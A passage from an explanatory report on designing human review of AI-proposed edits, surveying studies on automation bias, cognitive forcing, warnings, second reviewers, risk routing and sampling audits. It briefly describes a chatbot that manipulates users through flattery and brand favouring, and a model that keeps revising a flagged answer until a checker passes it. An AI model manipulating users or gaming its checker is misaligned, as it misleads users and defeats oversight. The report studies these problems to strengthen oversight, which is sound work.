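so about 29 of the 200 memories would be wrong, even if every one was right when the user approved it. More careful approval would not prevent this. The user would have to check old memories again, or the assistant could let them expire.

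A user may also see a bad answer without realising that a memory caused it. If the assistant showed which memories it had used, the user could correct the memory along with the answer. This might work better than asking the user to approve each new memory before it is saved, which could lead to habituation.

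## Which changes to a single review help people catch errors?

The changes with the best evidence make a wrong proposal easier to recognise. Changes that only slow people down or ask them to think harder reduced errors in a well-known 2021 experiment, but several later tests found no benefit.

One likely reason is that more thought doesn't always reveal the error. A forced pause might get the editor to open the obituary, but it won't help them recognise the wrong novelist.

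### Thinking before seeing the suggestion

Doctors have used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap diagnoses, an approach called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals.

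In some versions, workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the cognitive forcing versions, they had to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

| Version | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

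When workers saw a wrong suggestion immediately, their accuracy fell by 41 percentage points, and cognitive forcing recovered 19 of those points. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ measurably, so a simple delay may work about as well as having workers answer first.

Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made workers reject some good advice. The averages imply that when the suggestion was correct, workers chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. At those rates, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of suggestions were wrong. In a queue of 1,000 proposals with 30 errors, reviewers would catch about 6 more errors but make about 49 more wrong decisions on correct proposals. This is a rough estimate from small differences, and approving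 an edit is simpler than choosing from ten ingredients, but the trade-off is probably real.

Workers also tended to do worse on wrong suggestions when using the versions they liked and trusted more. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the view that doctors and lawyers may put up with tools that demand extra thought, but that people doing routine work usually abandon them.

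In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing helped people spot which ingredient the AI had missed, by similar amounts whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. This task is closer to what a reviewer does than choosing the best replacement, where forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helps that group, but this was true only for choosing replacements.

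### When answering first did not help

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. With an AI's help, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none.

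Answering first did not improve accuracy. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who answered first got 52% right and the others got 65%. With only 24 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven, so this is weak evidence that answering first reduces accuracy.

But it gave little protection. The physicians' unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so they still had the skill to notice that something was wrong. In the last block, the AI's output contradicted every right answer and supported every wrong one, and some physicians gave up right answers to follow it. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted afterwards that the AI had become less reliable.

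Answering first helps only if people trust their own answer when the AI disagrees. That may be easier when judging a photograph of a meal than a faint heart murmur. The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which may have confused people, but the physicians did not reliably override the AI in the earlier blocks either.

Another failure comes from psychiatry. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that Vejandla and colleagues tried three forms of cognitive forcing on 373 people judging patients' risk of violence. None reduced the effect of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people less inclined to effortful thinking. This may be because thinking harder about one patient doesn't reveal that a model exaggerates the risk for a whole group.

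If the library's software hides the proposed year and asks the editor to find the birth year in the obituary, the editor will still type 1877, the year the model proposed. Asking which books the dead writer wrote would be more likely to expose the mistake.

### Explanations that make checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people on when explanations help. In most of them, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

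People who saw the route drawn as a line accepted fewer wrong exits in the largest mazes, but there was no measurable difference in the small and medium ones. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze 50 squares wide, while a small maze takes little effort either way. The explanation also had to be easy to use. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", people accepted about as many wrong exits as those who saw no explanation.

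Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this in terms of costs and benefits: people check when checking seems worth the effort. For example, suppose that an error in the catalogue takes an hour to repair later and that a check catches 80% of errors. If 3% of proposals are wrong, checking one saves an average of

0.03 × 0.80 × 3,600 seconds = 86 seconds

so a one-minute check is worthwhile. If only 1% are wrong, the saving is 29 seconds and a one-minute check is not worthwhile, but a 20-second check still is. As the model improves, checking has to become quicker to remain worth the time. The editor may also never have to do the repair, in which case even a quick check has little benefit for them personally.

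In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. However, software that can detect when a route crosses a wall could reject the route without human review. A library's software could likewise hold back a proposal when the obituary's date of death contradicts the one in the catalogue.

The mazes were also easier to review than most edits because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. A language model's explanation can be wrong without looking wrong. Even an accurate explanation, such as "The obituary says that she was born in 1877", can support a wrong edit if the obituary has the wrong year. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were.

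Designers can also leave out part of an explanation so people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial explanation than when they saw none, but a complete solution worked even better. This fits the maze results, because hiding part of a useful explanation makes checking take longer.

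### What to show beside an edit

When an edit changes a birth year, the screen could show the relevant passage from the obituary next to the old and new values, so the editor doesn't have to open a link and search for it. But if the passage is only "born in 1877" and the obituary is for someone else, the editor will confirm the year faster without noticing that it's the wrong person.

The screen should therefore also show the details that identify the person. It could show the obituary's list of books, birthplace and date of death beside the catalogue's details for the novelist. If the two lists of books share no titles, the editor can see the problem in seconds.

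The software should choose this material independently of the model's argument for the change. A model that has confused two writers will probably pick a passage that supports its conclusion. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticizes cognitive forcing on similar grounds, because it usually still explains only the machine's own decision. The paper argues for support built around competing hypotheses instead. In the library, that could mean showing the evidence for both 1871 and 1877. This would take more work to build and more time to read, so it makes most sense for changes where a mistake would matter.

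The software could also describe a problem without recommending an answer. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, clinicians and other participants decided whether to call the police, with advice from an AI that was sometimes biased. When the biased AI recommended calling the police, both groups tended to follow it. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions were unbiased. Flags from an unbiased AI still had some influence on clinicians, whose odds of calling the police were about 57% higher when it flagged a risk.

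An editor might similarly see "these two sources give different birth years" instead of "change 1871 to 1877". The editor would then have to investigate before answering, which is slower. When the model was right, flagging the conflict would also be less persuasive than proposing the edit.

### Making rejection easier and approval harder

In a study by Beck and colleagues, workers rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right value, so an editor should be able to reject a proposal with one click and leave the correction for later. The software should also not preselect approval. These changes are easy to make, but they may mostly make people more willing to reject, so editors could reject more correct proposals as well as catch more errors.

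Making approval harder can have a larger effect, as the hard-stop trial in Philadelphia showed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of security warnings that temporarily blocked a risky action and drew attention to the important information. People who saw these warnings were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. The same paper cites evidence that people get used to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows this. Temporary blocks are therefore better suited to occasional risky edits than to every item in a queue.

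Requiring a reason for approvals as well as rejections would make approving take about as much effort as rejecting, but reviewers could write "looks fine" every time, much as the physicians in Alabama chose meaningless override reasons.

A question with a checkable answer might work better. The software could require the editor to name one book mentioned in the obituary before approving the year, then compare the title with the novelist's other records. The question would be hard to answer without opening the source, but at 30 seconds per proposal, it would add more than eight hours of work to a queue of 1,000.

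### Limits on unedited machine text

Wikipedia's Content Translation tool gives users a machine translation of an article to revise. It measures how much of the machine's text they have left unchanged, warns them if they have changed too little, and can block publication. Each language's Wikipedia can adjust the limits.

This discourages people from publishing raw output, and it makes sense when machine translations contain mistakes throughout. But the amount of editing is a poor measure of how carefully someone checked. Suppose the tool translates a 300-word biography perfectly except for the birth year. A translator who checks every sentence and fixes the year changes only one word, while someone who swaps 60 words for synonyms without reading the original changes a fifth of the text and leaves the error in place. Some of the physicians who reviewed drafted messages also edited a faulty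 draft but kept its error.

As translation improves, a fixed limit on unchanged text will force people to make more and more unnecessary changes. It also can't help with very short edits, such as a proposed birth year, which an editor can only accept or replace. A rule against unchanged text would prevent the editor from accepting a correct year.

### Labels and warnings

Labeling text as AI-written is easy and might make people more careful. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, tested how such labels affect editing. They asked 297 people with backgrounds in computer science to edit research paper abstracts, some of them published and others written by a language model. The researchers told only some of the editors which kind they had, and paid editors a bonus if reviewers accepted their edited version.

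Without labels, people made more changes to the human-written abstracts than to the AI-written ones, which they found more readable. With labels, they changed both by similar amounts, mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less. The label only slightly affected how they edited AI-written text.

This is some evidence against relying on labels, but the study measured how much people edited and did not plant errors for them to find. In a queue like the library's, where every proposal comes from a model, editors would also learn nothing new from the label.

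A warning about a particular item is more informative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without help, and 53.7% when a separate AI monitored the conversation and warned them as the manipulation happened.

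Neither briefing people about such tactics in advance nor requiring a written response to each warning significantly reduced this rate, which was 63.0% with the written response. Each group had only about 30 people, so the written response may have had a modest effect in either direction, but the result gives no reason to add the extra work.

People did not become noticeably better at identifying manipulation themselves, and four out of five never reported a manipulative message. The warning seems to have helped them with the immediate decision without teaching them what to look for, so they would probably still be vulnerable when the monitor missed something.

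In the library, a useful warning might be "the catalogue contains two writers with this name". The software could generate it from the catalogue without judging whether the proposal is right. But if it appeared for every common surname, editors would soon learn to ignore it.

### Accountability and rewards

People may check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes an experiment in which people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

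Money can have a similar effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they solved correctly. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people could use an AI that sometimes gave faulty answers. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that incentives raised the share of faulty answers they overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even with incentives and feedback, their accuracy was 44 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

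A reward for each right answer gives everyone a reason to check the next item, unlike the bonus for top performers in Beck and colleagues' experiment, which had no effect. A library can't easily offer such a reward, because the right decision is usually known only for seeded errors and proposals that someone has checked again.

Accountability also needs to cover both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. If the library blames editors only for errors that get through, they can stay safe by rejecting anything doubtful. Approving everything becomes the safest choice when the library tracks only how many proposals they clear.

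Accountability also can't make up for a lack of time or information. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an argument that clinicians overseeing AI need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. An editor who has ten seconds per proposal and no access to the newspaper archive doesn't have these. Recording that editor's name in the log would identify someone to blame but wouldn't make the error easier to catch.

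### Practice with errors

New reviewers usually start with easy proposals that are mostly right, which may teach them to trust the system too much. A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, deliberately gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions first, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Every radiologist started with ten correct suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how much that start contributed to the errors.

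Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives more direct evidence from an experiment in which people who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although some complacency remained. Brief exposure to failures may not be enough. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment did no better after three wrong suggestions at the start, but nobody explained those errors to them.

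Training could instead teach editors how the model tends to fail. An editor who has practised on ten cases of mistaken identity, and learned what gave each one away, will know to compare the lists of books. This helps only while the model keeps making the same kind of mistake, so the examples would need updating.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training people to recognise signs of fatigue and rotating them between tasks. Both measures are plausible, but their paper does not test them. Rotation would take experienced editors away from subjects they know well.

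### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed. The careful reviewer described at the start lets through 6 of the 30 errors in 1,000 proposals. If a second reviewer is equally careful and makes independent mistakes, and either reviewer can reject a proposal, only about 1 error gets through. But together they reject 38 good proposals instead of 19, and review takes almost twice as long.

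Two hurried reviewers are much less useful. If each catches 10% of errors, together they catch 19%, so they miss 24 of the 30. One careful reviewer would catch far more errors in the same total time, provided a careful review takes no more than twice as long as a hurried one.

Reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. If the obituary on the screen is about another writer but nothing in it shows this, two editors who rely on it will both wrongly approve 1877. Each may also check less because they expect the other to do it. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

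To make the second review more independent, the library could hide the first editor's decision and have the second editor start from a different source. It could also hide the proposed year, since two people who see the same wrong suggestion are likely to make the same mistake. When the two editors disagree, someone has to look at the evidence again, which adds work.

The second reviewer could also be another AI model, but false evidence can mislead models too. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool. False notes that a safety check was present reduced the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms did much less damage because the models were less likely to accept them without question.

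Instructions in the prompt did not reliably fix this. It worked better to have the model verify each note in a separate step and then show it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. For knowledge edits, a second model should therefore check the source before reading the first model's assurance that the names match.

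### How the designs compare

| Design | Strength of evidence | Main cost | Known or likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering or waiting before seeing a suggestion | Mixed: a clear benefit in one experiment, none in later ones | Time, user annoyance and probably more false rejections | Physicians gave up right answers to follow a failing AI |
| Evidence that makes checking quicker | Good in maze experiments, but record edits may differ | Building the display | No benefit if the explanation is hard to use or the task is already easy |
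| A flag without a recommendation | One relevant experiment | The reviewer has to find the answer | Less influence when the machine is right |
| One-click rejection | Good evidence that effort affects rejections, little that it improves accuracy | Possibly more false rejections | Does not help people recognise subtle errors |
| A required reason or response | Weak | Time on every item | People give meaningless reasons |
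| A minimum amount of editing | Little direct evidence | Unnecessary changes | Rewording can leave the error in place |
| A label disclosing AI authorship | One experiment, with little effect on the editing of AI text | Almost none | Uninformative when every item has one |
| A warning on a suspicious item | One small experiment with a clear benefit | A reliable detector | Habituation if there are too many warnings |
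| Accountability or rewards | Fairly good in laboratory tasks | Measuring whether decisions were right | Defensive rejections, or blame without time to check |
| Practice with errors | Limited but encouraging | Training time and fresh examples | Some complacency remains |
| A second reviewer | Large benefit in theory, but it depends on independence | Nearly double the review time and more false rejections | Both reviewers rely on the same misleading evidence |

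## Which proposals should a person read when there are too many?

If a library's model makes 1,000 proposals a day and its editors have four hours to review them, each proposal gets 14.4 seconds. In that time an editor can see that a proposal changes 1871 to 1877, but probably can't open the obituary and work out who it is about.

Naito (2026) writes in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviewers can review every item properly only if the total time the items need is no more than the time they have. Otherwise, some items go unread or all of them get less attention. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

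If the workload keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays the problem by about 2.6 years. Patent offices can't control how many applications they receive, but a library that runs its own model can ask it for fewer proposals. The library would then lose some good changes. If it wants to keep them all, it will have to leave some proposals unread. He et al., who studied the software company where the load per reviewer doubled, advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

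### When reading is worth the time

Let L be the loss from an error that gets through, measured in minutes of work. With an error rate e and a catch rate c, reading one proposal saves e × c × L minutes on average, so it pays when

e × c × L > minutes needed to read the proposal

Suppose 1% of proposals are wrong, a careful editor catches 60% of the errors, and each error that gets through takes 500 minutes to trace and repair. Reading a proposal then saves 0.01 × 0.60 × 500 = 3 minutes of repair on average, so it is worth reading if that takes less than three minutes. If the editor catches only 10% of errors, the limit falls to half a minute.

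Refusing good proposals reduces the benefit of reading. If the editor wrongly refuses 2% of them and each refusal deprives the library of an hour's worth of value, the average loss is about 1.2 minutes per proposal, which reduces the benefit from three minutes to 1.8.

The loss varies far more between proposals than the other quantities do, as some made-up but plausible figures show.

| Proposal | Error rate | Catch rate | Loss from an error | Reading time it justifies |
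|---|---|---|---|---|
| A punctuation change | 1% | 90% | 1 minute | Half a second |
| A minor novelist's birth year | 1% | 60% | 1 hour | 22 seconds |
| A birth year that many other libraries copy | 1% | 60% | 500 minutes | 3 minutes |
| A rule that will change 5,000 birth years | 10% | 50% | 50 hours | 2.5 hours |

A proposal can pass this test and still not be worth reading in the day's four hours, because reading others may save more per minute. At three minutes each, the editors can read 80 of the 1,000 proposals. If they pick 80 at random, they will see 0.8 of the day's 10 errors on average and catch about 0.5. If they instead skim all 1,000 and catch 10% of the errors, they will catch 1.

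Reading a few proposals carefully is therefore worse than skimming all of them, unless the library can flag the risky ones. In this example, the 80 proposals would need to contain at least 1.7 of the 10 errors, about twice as many as a random 80 would.

### The case for approving without reading

When the model is more accurate than the editor, reading its proposals can make the record worse. Suppose every good proposal corrects an old mistake, so that refusing it leaves the mistake in place. If f is the false rejection rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

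e × c > (1 − e) × f

The careful reviewer from the first section catches 80% of errors and refuses 2% of good proposals. If 1% of 1,000 proposals are wrong, that reviewer stops 8 errors but refuses about 20 good corrections. The catalogue would be more accurate if nobody had reviewed the proposals. To do more good than harm, the reviewer would have to refuse fewer than about 0.8% of the good proposals.

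Experiments give this argument some support. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), where people were better than the AI in those experiments, working together improved on the people's own results by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54.

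*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which showed no overall effect in either direction. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers a newer and almost entirely different set of experiments, all with generative AI. Across 171 comparisons, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, although they usually did better than people alone.

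AI agents found the newer studies and extracted their results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The comparison is also demanding because it is made against whichever side did better, which an organisation can't know when it has to choose. Luck will sometimes make one side look better than it is, so the comparison probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. The experiments cover many kinds of task, so they can't show how much an approval queue in particular would lose.

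A better model can also make people less useful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

People may still have something to add. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. That was an exploratory comparison between studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. But the result fits the idea that editors should take full charge of some proposals instead of glancing at all of them.

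### What average accuracy leaves out

A library that stops reading proposals will probably have a second model check them, and the two models may miss the same errors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work, where one model audited others from a different family. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the second model catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. Then 2 errors remain if it can recognise all 10, but 6 remain if, like the first model, it can't recognise 5 of them. An editor who is less accurate overall might still catch some of those 6, for example by knowing that two novelists had the same name.

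Average accuracy also counts a misplaced comma and a tenfold overdose as one error each. Naito argues that where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, the absolute number of serious failures is what matters, and that number rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

The reading threshold can account for severe errors through L. If one proposal in 10,000 contains an error that does harm equivalent to losing 100,000 minutes, and a reader would catch half of these errors, then five minutes of reading is justified for every proposal of that kind. But most organisations will have seen few such errors or none, so it is hard for them to know whether the rate is one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. It is therefore safer to select these proposals by what they could damage, such as every change to a dose, than by how likely they seem to be wrong.

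The last objection is about responsibility. Naito argues that a person who is accountable for an approval and relies on an unverified AI checker is certifying something nobody has reviewed. Naito also cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system without real control over it.

This is a strong argument against putting an editor's name on changes the editor has not read, but a weaker one against openly disclosed automation. The library could label unread changes as published automatically and hold whoever approved the process responsible for them. This may not be allowed for significant decisions about people, where the law can require meaningful human involvement.

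### When sending more to a reviewer makes things worse

So far the catch rate has stayed the same however many proposals an editor reads. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous item is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, items already reviewed − capacity))

With a capacity of 25 items, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25, catches half of the dangerous items after 50, and catches only a fifth after 65 or more.

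Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, of which 83 needed approval or had to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk. Actions that scored above a chosen threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
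|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending a reviewer fewer actions lets some dangerous ones through unseen, but the reviewer is less tired and judges the rest better. Up to a point, sending fewer means catching more dangerous actions overall.

Turan presents this as a result of the model, not a finding about people. The model's reviewer starts with perfect accuracy, loses two percentage points with every item past capacity, however easy the item is, and never recovers. Turan chose these numbers without measuring anyone. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which gives some support for the decline but none for the perfect start.

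An earlier model in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that reviewers improve as they warm up, then decline, and recover overnight. If that is closer to the truth, very short sessions are not ideal either. These reviewers were also simulated.

Turan's result also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees items. Even the most tired reviewer in the model catches a fifth of the dangerous ones, so reviewing an extra item at the end of the session can only help. An extra item does harm when it comes before a more dangerous one and uses up attention. Someone supervising a coding agent has to answer its requests as they come, but editors can sort their queue to read the riskiest proposals first. Under Turan's assumptions, a longer queue would then never let more errors through.

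The best shares in the table don't apply to a library, because two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, while a catalogue's queue might contain one error in a hundred.

### Automatic checks first

Software can reject some wrong proposals before anyone sees them, such as a birth year for a novelist that falls after their first book was published. This usually takes the least effort, but it changes how useful it is for a person to read the remaining proposals.

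Suppose the checks remove half of the errors, mostly the easy ones. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and editors catch perhaps 40% of the remaining errors instead of 60%. If each missed error wastes 500 minutes, reading a proposal saves an average of one minute instead of three. The library should then spend less time on review, or move that time to proposals that the checks can't assess.

### One decision for many edits

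Grouping related edits saves time when one judgement settles all of them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which of Meta's code changes can skip human review. When a program makes changes by a fixed rule, Meta can vet the rule once and accept every change it produces, but changes written by a language model each go through their own checks because the model's output varies.

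In the library, an editor could make one decision about converting 200 dates to a new format. If the conversion is wrong, the first few examples will probably show it. A few examples are not enough for 200 birth years taken from 200 obituaries, as with Wikipedia's short bot trials. If 1% of the changes are wrong, an editor who checks 20 of them without making a mistake has only an 18% chance of seeing an error.

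### Daily limits

The law has long limited how many cervical smears one person in a laboratory may read. The US rule, as reproduced by OMB.report, allows at most 100 slides per person in 24 hours. Within that maximum, a supervisor sets each person's limit, based partly on re-reading 10% of the cases that the person called negative, and reassesses it at least every six months. Under the rule's text, as quoted by ASCT (2012), a society for the people who do this work, 100 is an absolute maximum that laboratories must not use as a target.

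Even so, the maximum may be too high. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, reports that heavier workloads reduce accuracy and increase missed cases, and that most people can't manage 100 slides a day even with computer assistance. In August, New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed a standard that would allow 80 slides in a working day of at least eight hours, or six minutes each.

Unlike the daily cap on image suggestions for new Wikipedia editors, a limit based on measured performance is meant to stop careful reviewers from becoming careless. It also gives them a reason to refuse more work.

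A daily reading limit leaves open what happens to the remaining proposals. If the library's editors read 80 a day and the other 920 wait, the backlog will pass 18,000 within 20 working days. Naito argues that a visible backlog is still better than a hidden decline in the quality of review, because someone can then decide openly what to do about it. That seems right, but the library would do better to also limit how many proposals the model makes. Meta caps each of its automated tasks at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day.

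### Routing by risk and reversibility

RADAR runs each code change through several filters. It first excludes certain kinds of code, such as code under financial reporting rules. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident, and a language model reads the code and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Changes that fail any step go to a person.

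The system lets an AI task skip human review only if the task's changes caused no incidents over the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. The safest 50% of changes can qualify if the task has a strong record, compared with the safest 20% for other tasks.

In an example Adams and colleagues give, the goal of the risk score is to catch 60% of the changes that would cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. If the library had an equally good score, 100 of its 1,000 daily proposals would contain 6 of the 10 errors. The editors could give each of those 100 proposals 2.4 minutes. If they caught 60% of those 6 errors, they would stop between three and four a day, compared with one if they skimmed everything. The other 4 errors would enter the catalogue unread.

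RADAR has put more than 331,000 changes into Meta's code. People reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those it reviewed caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Because RADAR deliberately selects the safest changes, these figures show that it can find changes that rarely cause trouble, but not how many more problems human reviewers would have prevented. Meta could measure that by randomly sending half of the eligible changes to people.

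Meta also relaxed its limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety did not suffer, but they give incident and revert rates only for the whole period, which could hide a modest increase.

Better evidence for routing comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,915 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of mammograms went to one radiologist.

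*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, with 44.2% less reading to do and no significant increase in false positives. In the trial's final results, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI support and 73.8% without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

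The software also helped the radiologists interpret the images, so the results can't be attributed to the routing alone. A person still looked at every mammogram, so the trial is good evidence for moving attention from low-risk cases to high-risk ones, but weaker evidence for leaving the low-risk ones unread.

Routing should also depend on how easily someone can undo a mistake. Being able to restore the old value with one click helps only if somebody notices the error. Suppose a wrong entry takes 10 minutes to fix and wastes half a minute of users' time each day until then. The total loss is 20 minutes if someone finds the error after 20 days, but more than six hours if it takes two years. Some effects also outlast the correction, as when another library has already copied a wrong year.

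Meta uses two intermediate options. Approved changes from automated sources wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them. People can publish some of their own changes immediately, and a colleague reviews the code afterwards.

### Publishing first and auditing a sample

For proposals that are easy to undo, the library could publish everything and have editors check a random sample. Most errors would still get through, but editors could learn from the sample whether the proposals are good enough to publish unread.

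Suppose the editors check 300 randomly chosen edits and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If the editors check 300 proposals and find no errors, the library can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In general, after n checks without an error, this upper bound is about 3/n. One error in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the editors would need about 3,000 checks without an error.

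A bound of 1% is not very reassuring for a large queue. If the library publishes 900 unread edits a day, the clean sample is still compatible with almost 9 errors a day. It also provides almost no evidence about a disastrous error that occurs once in 10,000 edits.

The calculation assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Auditors should therefore spend more time on each edit than ordinary reviewers and start from an independent source when possible. The result also applies only to edits like those in the sample, so a new model or a new source of obituaries requires a new sample.

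Testing more kinds of edit makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. Suppose the library tests 20 kinds, each with a true error rate of 1%, and stops reading any kind that passes 300 checks without an error. There is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Keeping that chance to about 5% would take about 600 clean checks for each kind.

An audit can also include more of the cases where errors are more likely. A proposal from New York's Wadsworth Center (2016) would have laboratories re-examine at least 10% of the cervical slides they had read as negative, combining randomly selected cases with cases from higher-risk patients. Checking the higher-risk cases may uncover more errors, but only the random cases give a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

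The library might then split a day's 1,000 proposals into three groups: 600 formatting changes under a rule that someone has vetted, 300 easily reversible changes that go live at once, and the 100 riskiest proposals. The editors spend two minutes on each of the 100 riskiest and on each of 20 reversible changes chosen at random, which takes four hours. After 15 working days, they have audited 300 reversible changes.

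### When the risk score is wrong

All of this depends on the score, which can rate a wrong edit as low-risk. An obituary from a reputable newspaper that gives the novelist's exact name and a clear date of birth would make the change to 1877 look very low-risk. If the obituary is about someone else, the same features that led the model to propose the change may also make the risk score too low. Sending more proposals to editors won't help much if errors like this stay near the bottom of the list.

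*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows that even repeated high scores can be misleading. One model answered questions about financial reports, and a stronger model scored each answer from 0 to 1 and gave feedback, for up to ten rounds. Cho and Sun wanted at most 5% of the answers released without human review to be wrong. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 covered 77% of the questions, but 5.72% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores avoided errors but covered only 1.3% of the questions.

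Giving the model more attempts could make a passing score less trustworthy. On the hardest questions, 13% of the answers that scored at least 0.90 in the first round were wrong, compared with 25% of those that first reached that score later. Harder questions probably needed more rounds, which may explain some of the difference. But a model that keeps revising until it passes may also produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts. A library should therefore be wary of letting its model rewrite a flagged proposal until the flag disappears.

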